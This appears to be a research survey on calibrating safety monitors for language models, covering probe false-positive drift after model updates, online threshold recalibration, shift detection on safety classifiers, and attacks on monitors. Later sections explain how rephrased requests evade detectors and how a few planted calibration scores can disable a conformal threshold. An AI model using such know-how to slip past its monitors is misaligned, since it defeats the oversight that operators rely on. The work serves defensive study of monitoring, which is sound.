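When a company updates the model that a probe monitors, every score can change even if users send the same prompts. If the update moves the average benign activation by a vector d, the average benign score from a linear probe with weights w moves by w·d. If harmful scores move by the same amount, the probe ranks cases as well as before, so its AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now gives a different false alarm rate.

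Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how false-positive rates changed after 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold so that at most 1% of benign calibration prompts reached it, and kept the probe and threshold fixed after the update. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which gave 18 comparisons in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

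| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
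| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates. If the scores were normally distributed, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this increase. Detection rose as well, because harmful scores also moved up. In the last row, the scores fell, and the probe lost half of its detections.

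The largest rises in the false-positive rate mostly came from turning a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. A company that monitors a chatbot will more often replace one instruction-following model with another, and such updates usually raised the rate less. Four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 changed it by between −22% and +6%. But Shire and Kim also used different data and prompt formats for most of the base models, so they don't attribute the difference to the type of update alone. The effect also depended on which activations the probe used. When they used the activation at the last position instead of an average over the user's message, the false-positive rate fell by more than half after the Llama update instead of doubling.

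Changes in the mean and standard deviation of benign scores explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim rescaled the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. In their second set of updates, this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests on different layers, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 tests where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the method succeeded in 77% with both adjustments and 41% with the mean alone. The spread therefore matters as well as the mean, as in the comparison of tails above. Because the calculation uses the new scores, it can't predict the change before the update exists.

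The relative changes were smaller at a looser target, as the steepness of a normal tail would suggest. With a 5% threshold, the largest increase was 5.2-fold instead of 17.4-fold, and the rate doubled in five comparisons instead of ten. A fivefold increase from 5% still means wrongly flagging about a quarter of benign prompts.

The false-positive rate can change more for some users than it does on average. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the overall rate by 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous.

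Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves. After 25 steps of training on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions. More training did not make the damage worse. The safety training moved benign activations almost at right angles to the probe's direction (a cosine of 0.04, where 1 would be parallel), but far enough to shift their scores towards the harmful side. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ratios could differ in another.

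Updating a model can also make a probe rank inputs less accurately, which no new threshold can repair. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were affected most often (57% of tests), and probes for whether the model would refuse a request least often (8%). Retraining the probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations but in a different direction.

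*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used only 256 or 512 examples to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Shire and Kim cite average AUROC losses of 5.1 to 9.7 points for its standard probes, compared with a median loss of about 0.9 points in their own fine-tuning runs. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the gap.

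*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated drift in the embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) that some safety classifiers read. A drift of 1% to 2% made the classifiers fail, so the paper recommends retraining them with every model update. But the real updates that Shire and Kim measured left the ranking almost intact, so retraining every time would often be unnecessary. A classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the model's activations, but its scores for replies can still move if the new model writes longer answers or uses a different style.

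On a busy service, the flag rate would soon reveal an increase in false alarms from 1% to 15%. A fall like the one after the second Mistral update is easier to miss because it looks like an improvement. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels new cases, which may take days or weeks.

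An operator can check for both problems before releasing an update by running stored benign prompts through the new model and counting the alarms. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this check identified 93.6% of the layers at which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 1.9%. The stored-prompt check also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other layers. It can't detect whether the users have changed as well, because the stored prompts come from old traffic.

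## Can the threshold be recalibrated while the detector runs?

An operator can recalibrate a threshold while the detector runs, but the methods with the strongest guarantees require labels showing which recent cases were benign, and few operators have those labels. Methods that use only unlabelled scores can treat a rise in harm as a change in ordinary traffic.

### A rolling window of recent scores

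The simplest method recomputes the threshold at regular intervals from the latest scores, for example as the 99th percentile of the past week's traffic. It needs no labels, but it controls the flag rate instead of the false-positive rate, so about 1% of traffic raises an alarm regardless of what the traffic contains.

Suppose benign scores are normal with a mean of 0, harmful scores are normal with a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of traffic and catches 95% of harmful exchanges. Now suppose the harmful share rises to 2%. A fixed threshold would still catch 95%, and the flag rate would jump to 2.9%, a clear warning. With a rolling window, the threshold rises to 4.0 as the new traffic fills the window. The flag rate returns to 1%, and the detector catches only half of the harmful exchanges. On a service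 with a million exchanges a day, it misses about 10,000 of them instead of 950. DSPOT, which subtracts a local average from each score, can hide a gradual rise in scores in the same way, and an attacker could cause such a rise.

Leaving flagged cases out of the window, as SPOT does, causes the opposite problem. If the operator discards the top 1% of scores and takes the 99th percentile of what remains, the next threshold flags 1.99% of unchanged benign traffic. After the window has refreshed ten times, the threshold flags 10.5%. Reviewers can correct this by checking the alarms and returning only the false ones to the window.

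A long window adapts too slowly when conditions change, but a short one contains too few high scores to fit a tail. The top 5% of a window of 100 images, for example, is only five scores. Gibert, Patel and Chellappa (2015), in *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection*, looked for broken and missing rail fasteners in 813,148 images from 85 miles of track. Lighting and clutter changed along the route, so false alarms came in clusters.

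They solved this by fixing the tail index at zero and borrowing data to estimate the tail's scale. In that estimate, the training data counted as 400 high scores and the rest of the same mile as 100, while the window itself supplied about five. The window therefore mainly determined where the tail began. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method raised the detection rate from 95.4% to 99.3%. They used recorded video, so each window could include images from further down the track, whereas a live detector has only past scores.

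A threshold can also move too slowly. Alcarria and colleagues update their spacecraft threshold every month by averaging the latest fit, weighted 5%, with the previous threshold, weighted 95%. After a lasting change in the scores, the threshold takes about 14 months to move halfway to its new level. They also retrain the detector every month, which can abruptly change the scale of its scores. The resulting mismatch between the threshold and the scores may explain some of the 19.9% false-positive rate on their second mission.

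### Weights from density ratios

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) keeps the old calibration cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. For a safety detector, the weight w(x) of an input x would be its density ratio, or how common x is among new benign cases divided by how common it was among old ones. If chemists' share of benign messages rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, each message from a chemist in the calibration set gets a weight of 5, and every other message gets 95/99, or about 0.96.

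The conformal p-value of a new case with input x and score s becomes

p = [w(x) + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least s] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration cases]

and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

If the density ratios are exactly right, the average false-positive rate is at most α. But reweighting cannot correct for inputs that could never have appeared in the calibration set. For example, if benign users start writing in a language that was absent before, the density ratio for their messages is infinite.

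Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this loss with an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 8,600 for 10,000 calibration messages, 100 of them from chemists. This measure can understate the loss of precision at the threshold. If the chemists' messages have the highest scores, 20 of them make up 1% of the total weight. The threshold for a 1% budget is then roughly the 20th-highest score instead of the 100th-highest, and its false-positive rate is about twice as variable.

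"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with a target error rate of 10%. After the mix of test cases was changed, ordinary conformal prediction had an error rate of 17.8%. Weighting reduced it to 9.2%, though results varied more between random splits. The true density ratios were known because the shift was created for the experiment.

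An operator usually has to estimate the ratios, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converting its odds into weights. New traffic is unlabelled and includes harmful cases. If these become more common, benign calibration cases that resemble them get more weight, which can raise the threshold. Wrong ratios also void the guarantee, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

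### Fixed weights that favour recent cases

Barber, Candès and colleagues avoid density ratios in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* by choosing the weights in advance. A natural choice for gradual drift is to give the k-th most recent calibration case a weight of ρᵏ, with ρ slightly below 1. The formula for p stays the same, with a weight of 1 for the new case. For independent cases,

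average false-positive rate ≤ α + 2 Σ w̃ₖ εₖ

where w̃ₖ is the k-th case's share of the total weight, including the new case's, and εₖ is the total variation distance between its distribution and the new case's.

Suppose this distance grows by one percentage point for every 10,000 benign cases. An unweighted calibration set of the latest 10,000 cases has an average age of 5,000 cases, so the bound for a 1% budget is 2%. Weighting the cases with ρ = 0.999 reduces the average age to about 1,000 cases and the bound to 1.2%.

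A stricter budget forces the threshold to adapt more slowly. The smallest possible p-value is 1 − ρ, so a budget of 0.01% requires ρ to be at least 0.9999. The calibration cases are then about 10,000 cases old on average, and the same drift can add as much as two percentage points to the bound, which is 200 times the budget.

Fixed weights preserve the ordinary guarantee if the traffic turns out not to have changed, but estimated density ratios don't. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. For a safety detector, the method needs a steady supply of recent cases known to be benign. Using a rolling window of such cases is a special case of the method, with a weight of 1 inside the window and 0 outside.

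### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't model the change in traffic at all. They adjust the working budget after every case, depending on whether the last decision was an error. Applied to false alarms, the rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here t counts benign cases, α is the target false-positive rate, and err(t) is 1 if case t raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The threshold for case t is the score that a share α(t) of calibration scores exceed. The step size γ determines how strongly the rule reacts.

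With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, each benign case that triggers no alarm raises α(t) by 0.005 percentage points, and each false alarm lowers it by 0.495 percentage points.

| Benign case | Working budget α(t) afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.000% |
| No alarm | 1.005% |
| False alarm | 0.510% |
| False alarm | 0.015% |
| False alarm | −0.480% |

When the budget is negative, the threshold is infinite, so no case can raise an alarm, however harmful. The budget returns to zero only after another 96 benign cases. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 for a target of 10%, where a single error has much less effect. A smaller step would make the threshold steadier but slower to follow a real change.

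Their long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. The working budget always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because a negative budget prevents alarms, which makes it rise, and a budget above 1 flags everything, which makes it fall. Adding up the updates over T benign cases gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of false alarms).

The left-hand side is bounded, so the average false-positive rate differs from α by at most

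(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

In the example this is 199/T, or 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 benign cases. The same equation limits excess false alarms much more tightly. Since α(T+1) is at least −γ, the total number of false alarms is at most αT + (α(1) + γ)/γ, which is 1,003 for 100,000 cases.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Suppose 10,000 consecutive benign messages score below the 40th percentile of the calibration set. None raises an alarm, so the working budget α(t) climbs to 51%. When normal traffic returns, the detector flags about half of it at first, and about 65 of the next 200 benign messages raise false alarms. The false alarm rate over all 10,200 messages is still only 0.6%. Capping α(t) at, say, 2% would prevent this burst and preserve the upper limit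 on false alarms, but the long-run rate could then stay below the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock-market volatility with a 10% target. They show results for four stocks for which a fixed budget clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's two-year averages stayed within the range expected from chance, and it also performed well on the other eight stocks they examined. But the actual volatility is known every day, whereas people running a safety detector rarely learn whether a message was harmful unless someone reviews it.

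### Reviewers see mostly the alarms

Without labels, an operator might count every alarm as an error. The adaptive rule would then, like a rolling window, hold the flag rate at 1% even if harm increased.

Labels for the alarms alone are nearly enough to control false positives. Every false alarm is among the labeled cases, and when harm is rare, the operator can treat all unflagged cases as benign with little error. But with a 0.1% false positive target and a million exchanges a day, reviewers would have to judge about 1,000 false alarms daily, and the detector would apply the old threshold to many more exchanges before each label arrived.

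Missed harm is much harder to measure than false alarms, because it lies among the cases nobody reviews. If the threshold drifts upwards, reviewers see fewer false alarms and may conclude that the detector has improved.

A random audit can correct for this. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) has people label every flagged case and a random share p of the rest. Each missed case that the audit finds counts as 1/p cases, which makes the estimate of the miss rate unbiased. (The paper calls anomalies that pass as normal "false positives", so its title is about what a safety team would call misses.)

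Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, use the same audit to update the scoring function as well as the threshold. They choose the threshold that flags the fewest normal cases while keeping an upper confidence bound on the miss rate within a limit. The bound holds at all times after an initial period, provided the distributions of normal and anomalous cases don't change. When anomalies change, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system adapts. To prove the guarantee, they estimate the miss rate only from labels collected after the current scoring function was trained, so they never train and calibrate a scoring function on the same case.

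When harm is rare, both the audit and the bound require a lot of human review. In the earlier example, the detector caught 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million. Auditing 1% of the unflagged exchanges takes about 10,000 reviews a day and finds a missed case about once every ten days. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the theoretical margin in *ASAT* stays above five percentage points until people have identified about 33,000 harmful cases.

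### Learning from a few labels

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system either decides a case itself, and never learns whether it was right, or asks for the true label, as when a monitor passes a case to a human. The algorithm chooses at random when to ask. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case, and the algorithm then uses the better thresholds more often.

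The system outputs a list of plausible labels, and the guarantee limits how often the list omits the right one. Over T cases, the algorithm requests labels for an expected share T^(−1/3) of them. Counting these requests as errors, the expected share of cases where the list contains the right label is at least β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3), where the operator chooses β and m is the number of candidate thresholds.

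With 32 thresholds and a million cases, the algorithm uses labels for 1% of them, and the guarantee falls 4.7 percentage points short of β. Reducing the shortfall to 0.1 points would take about 105 billion cases. The guarantee also averages over safe and harmful cases, so it doesn't directly limit the false-positive rate.

Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm with a small classifier that sorted prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier had been trained only on plain prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. Using about 5% of the labels, the algorithm needed somewhat longer lists of categories to include the right one as often as adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. On the rewritten prompts, increasing the number of candidate thresholds from 8 to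 64 shortened the average list from 5.75 categories to 2.99, but the share of lists that included the right category fell from 77.6% to 72.1%.

Other methods handle labels that arrive only occasionally or are sometimes wrong. Under "semi-bandit" feedback, the system outputs a list of candidate labels and learns the right one only if it is on the list. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that earlier work with this kind of partial feedback assumed independent cases from one unchanging distribution, and removes that assumption. Safety reviewers provide a different kind of partial feedback, because the labels they reveal depend on which cases the detector flagged.

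### Betting that the traffic has changed

An operator can leave the threshold fixed until there is evidence of a shift, instead of adjusting it continuously. A conformal test martingale measures that evidence through imaginary bets. Each new case gets a conformal p-value, computed by comparing its score with all earlier scores and breaking ties at random. If the traffic is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

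A simple bet starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. If a shift leaves the p-values evenly spread between 0 and 0.8, the money typically grows by about 7.5% per case and reaches 100 units after about 64 cases. A weak shift can escape detection, because the new cases join the comparison set and soon stop looking unusual.

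An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs two. One uses only the inputs and needs no labels. When it detects a change, the other starts to weight its p-values by estimated density ratios. This lets it adapt to a mild shift and raise an alarm only if the adaptation fails. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm but the one on inputs doesn't, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

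The weighted martingale needs the correct answer for every case. In tests on datasets of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, it detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases respectively, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracked the error rate directly. Both methods had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had omitted the assumption that the distribution of the next case can depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. They say the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

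An operator could run a martingale on a safety detector's scores without any labels. Its alarm would show that the scores had changed, but not whether the cause was a new group of ordinary users or a wave of attacks.

### Shift detection on four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Jun Wen Leong, 2026) is the most extensive test of shift detection on safety classifiers. Leong used two small classifiers based on DeBERTa (one is called Text-Moderation) and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five kinds. Each combination of classifier and shift had 20 runs with a window of 100 prompts and 20 with a window of 200.

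The shift detector compared a window of recent scores with a fixed set of reference scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. To compute this statistic, take the fraction of each set that lies below a given score, and find the largest gap between the two fractions at any score. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the detector on 50 harmless streams, recording the highest KS value in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for the overlap between successive windows, but 50 streams is a small sample for estimating a 97th percentile.

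The detector passed in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised its first alarm after the switch and stayed silent on a separate harmless stream. It raised an alarm at some point in every run, so the 106 failures were false alarms, not missed shifts. False alarms occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. The table shows the average delay in prompts across both windows.

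| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreaks | 24 | 25 | 28 | 42 |
| Long contexts | 25 | 30 | 44 | 47 |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 35 | 86 | 70 |
| Singlish | 32 | 33 | 83 | 94 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

Paraphrased harmful prompts took more than twice as long to detect with the larger classifiers as with DeBERTa. But adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimized to fool a classifier) took longest to detect with DeBERTa, the classifier they targeted. A shift detector tuned on one safety classifier therefore may not be as fast on another.

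The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the test measures how quickly the detector responds to changed scores, not whether the safety classifier has become less accurate. Even a classifier that scored every new harmful prompt correctly would set off the alarm. Some test sets had other flaws. Leong cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so two-thirds of the "long contexts" contained only the harmless text around the harmful passage. In a reviewed sample of paraphrases, 14% to 20% were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them.

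The switch was also far more abrupt than most changes in real traffic. By the time of the average alarm, new prompts made up nearly 40% of the shorter window. In a simulation with a steady mixture, the KS detector caught 80% of the shifts only when harmful prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, caught 80% when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. A rise in harmful prompts from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic is far below either level.

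When Leong used DeBERTa to score a varied mix of benign traffic (ordinary chats, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations), the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative mixture reduced it to 2.6%. The test may understate the problem, because Leong had first removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative ones. CUSUM's false-alarm rate reached 100% in one version of the test and barely changed in another, and Leong did not find out why.

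Leong also tried a martingale-style test that runs 50 overlapping bets. It raised false alarms on at most 1.0% of harmless streams for every classifier, with no separate tuning. However, those streams reused the 500 reference scores, which makes the result optimistic, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover streams that long. The test was also less sensitive than the KS detector, detecting 13% of shifts compared with 97% when shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of Llama Guard's traffic.

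For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference scores with a rolling window. This reduces alarms about slow, harmless drift, but it can also hide a slow rise in harm, because the rising scores become part of the reference.

### When the new weights have no effect

Leong's system responded to a shift alarm with weighted conformal prediction. It trained a logistic regression to distinguish old from new prompts by their embeddings and used the odds as weights, limited to between 0.1 and 10. The aim was a prediction set (a list containing "safe", "unsafe" or both) that included the right label 90% of the time.

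For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old and new embeddings perfectly. It gave every old prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so all the weights fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the calibration scores counted in the same proportions as before, and the method had almost no effect. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign. Only DeBERTa's results improved substantially. On paraphrases, the share of its sets that contained the right label rose from 39.5% to 78.5%, still short of the target.

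A regression can easily separate a few hundred examples perfectly when their embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Leong checked this by randomly splitting Text-Moderation's embeddings of harmless prompts into two groups, with no real shift between them. The regression still classified 94% of its training examples correctly but performed close to chance on new ones.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions restored useful weights for both larger classifiers. On the public jailbreaks, the share of sets that contained the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128. Leong did not test this on the other shifts. Llama Guard's effective sample size was only 20, which would make a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate very unreliable.

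The higher shares are weak evidence of successful adaptation. Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but all the calibration prompts were safe and all the shifted prompts were unsafe. A set that lists both labels always contains the correct one, and Leong did not measure how often the method produced such sets.

After a shift alarm, an operator can instead recalibrate on a random sample of new benign cases. By the binomial rule, 299 cases are enough for a 1% budget, as long as the traffic stays the same afterwards.

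## Do the guarantees hold against people trying to defeat the detector?

The false-positive guarantee still holds when people disguise harmful requests (evasion), but it does nothing to stop those requests from getting past the detector. The guarantee can fail if people influence the benign scores used to set the threshold (contamination or poisoning). Bista and colleagues draw this distinction for phishing, where disguising a phishing email changes the detection rate but tampering with the calibration emails undermines the guarantee.

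### Evasion

In the rolling-window example, where the average harmful score is four standard deviations above the average benign one, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches 95% of harmful requests. If attackers learn to rephrase their requests so that the scores fall by two standard deviations, the detector catches only 37%. The false-positive rate is still 1%, so an operator who tracks only false alarms would miss the drop in detection. All four threshold rules have this problem because they use only benign scores.

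Better detectors don't necessarily solve the problem. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to the defence.

An attacker can also send harmless messages that look suspicious. These change the benign traffic, so the guarantee no longer applies. On a service with a million benign exchanges a day and a 0.1% false-positive rate, 1,000 such messages would double the false alarms.

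### How much planted data each rule tolerates

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. The mean of N values has a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1), which is the worst possible value according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). The sigma rule has the same weakness because it uses the mean.

*When large n is not enough* (2015) explains that a quantile's breakdown point, the share of the data that must be corrupted to make the estimate arbitrarily wrong, is the smaller of the shares above and below the quantile. The breakdown point is 50% for the median but only 0.1% for a threshold that 0.1% of benign scores exceed. An attacker could corrupt that threshold with ten planted scores in a calibration set of 10,000, and a stricter false-alarm target would make the threshold even easier to corrupt.

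Fitting a distribution to the tail doesn't protect the threshold from a few extreme values. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) discusses banks, which must estimate the 99.9% quantile of their losses. With 5,000 recorded losses, five freak values make the empirical quantile meaningless and also ruin a maximum-likelihood fit of the generalized Pareto distribution.

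The table compares the rules on 10,000 benign scores that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Someone then adds a few scores of 100. The tail fits use a cut-off at the top 2% of the benign scores.

| Planted scores | Mean plus 3 standard deviations | Conformal, 0.1% target | Tail fit, 0.1% target | Tail fit, 0.001% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 26 |
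| 5 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 130 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 100 | 14.7 | 610 |

With nine or fewer planted scores, the conformal threshold hardly moves and can't exceed the highest genuine benign score. The tenth makes it jump to 100. The fitted thresholds start to move with the first planted score. For the 0.001% target, one planted score more than doubles the fitted threshold, and five raise it above the planted scores.

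Being more cautious about false alarms makes a threshold easier to corrupt. For 95% confidence of staying within the 0.1% budget, the binomial rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 10,000 scores, so an attacker can control it by planting five high scores. With the smallest calibration set the rule allows, the threshold is the highest score, so one planted score is enough.

The sigma rule can withstand planted scores better than a conformal threshold if scores have a maximum. Suppose benign scores run from 0 to 1, with a mean and standard deviation that are both 0.05. An attacker who adds ten scores of 1 to 10,000 benign ones raises the three-sigma threshold only from 0.20 to 0.23. The same ten scores would raise a conformal threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm target to 1, so the detector would never sound an alarm. The attacker would have to plant about 10% of the data to disable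 the sigma rule in the same way.

Lowering a threshold to cause false alarms takes far more planted data than raising it. To double a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attacker would need to add about 10,000 low scores to the 10,000 genuine ones. An attacker who could delete the ten highest benign scores would get nearly the same effect.

*Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (Ruckdeschel and Horbenko, 2010) studies tail fits that limit the influence of any single observation, though they lose some accuracy on clean data. But Horbenko and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain whether an extreme value is a one-off or a sign of more to come. If a robust fit discounts rare but genuine benign conversations, it will set the threshold too low.

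### Harmful cases left in by accident

Calibration data can be contaminated without an attacker, because an operator who calibrates on unreviewed traffic will include some harmful cases, and these usually have high scores. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that the false-positive rate then stays within the target but the detector catches fewer harmful cases. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives a short argument for this. If harmful scores tend to be higher than benign ones, one can pair each score in the contaminated set with a clean score that is no higher. Every p-value is then at least as large as it would have been with clean data, so benign cases raise no more alarms than they would have.

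According to the physics paper, the method "fails safe", but for a safety detector, missed detections may be the more dangerous error. The argument also doesn't hold if the harmful cases have low scores or contaminate the data used to train the detector.

Bashari and colleagues compared two ways of cleaning the calibration set. One deletes as many of the highest-scoring cases as there are outliers, without checking which cases are outliers. The other has people label the 50 highest-scoring cases and removes only the real outliers. The table shows averages over six image datasets with a 1% false-positive target.

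| Outliers in calibration set | False positives, no cleaning | False positives, top scores deleted | False positives, top 50 labelled | Gain in detection from labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

Deleting the highest scores without checking them makes the threshold too low, as does leaving flagged cases out of a rolling window. With a clean calibration set built from the same 50 labels, the detector could not raise any alarms, because 50 cases are too few for a 1% budget.

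Labelling works less well against deliberate contamination, because a planted message may be harmless and only look suspicious. A reviewer would correctly label such a message benign and keep it. To detect the contamination, the reviewer would also need to know where the messages came from and whether a few accounts supplied most of the top scores.

### Guarantees against altered inputs

Adversarially robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to inputs that an attacker has changed slightly. The operator first chooses which altered versions of an input the guarantee should cover, a set called the perturbation ball. For an image, this might be every version within a distance r of the original, where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

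The next step is to bound how far the score can move within the ball. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, describe an earlier method by Gendler and colleagues that averages the score over many noisy copies of the input. If s is a score between 0 and 1, δ is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal distribution, the smoothed score is

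S(x) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + δ)).

A change of size r or less can move S by at most r/σ. An operator who wants to limit missed attacks can therefore calibrate a threshold on harmful examples and then lower it by r/σ. Any harmful input that would have raised an alarm at the original threshold will still raise one after an attacker changes it by r or less.

The lower threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose smoothed scores have the same two normal distributions as in the evasion example. A threshold of 2.36 misses 5% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 0.9% of benign ones. Lowering the threshold to allow for r/σ = 0.5 raises the false-positive rate to 3.2%, and r/σ = 1 raises it to 8.8%. Adding more noise reduces r/σ but also obscures the input, so the scores may separate harmful from benign cases less well. Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by using the whole distribution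 of the noisy scores instead of only their average.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. A standard robustness certificate is a proof that no change within the ball alters the classifier's answer. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) estimate that each certificate takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input. They replace most of these with a single run, but the guarantee then limits errors only on average over inputs. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) also uses one noisy copy per input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

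Most of this work concerns images, and the bounds work poorly for free text. In the 2026 paper, a standard certificate for a news-topic classifier could guarantee an unchanged answer for 89.3% of articles if an attacker edited one token, but only 14.6% if the attacker edited five. With the method that needs less computation, the share fell from 70.7% for one inserted token to 4.5% for five. Someone making a harmful request can reword the whole message without changing its meaning, and the rewording may change every token. A ball large enough to contain such paraphrases would also contain many harmless messages, since adding or removing a few words can reverse what a sentence asks for.

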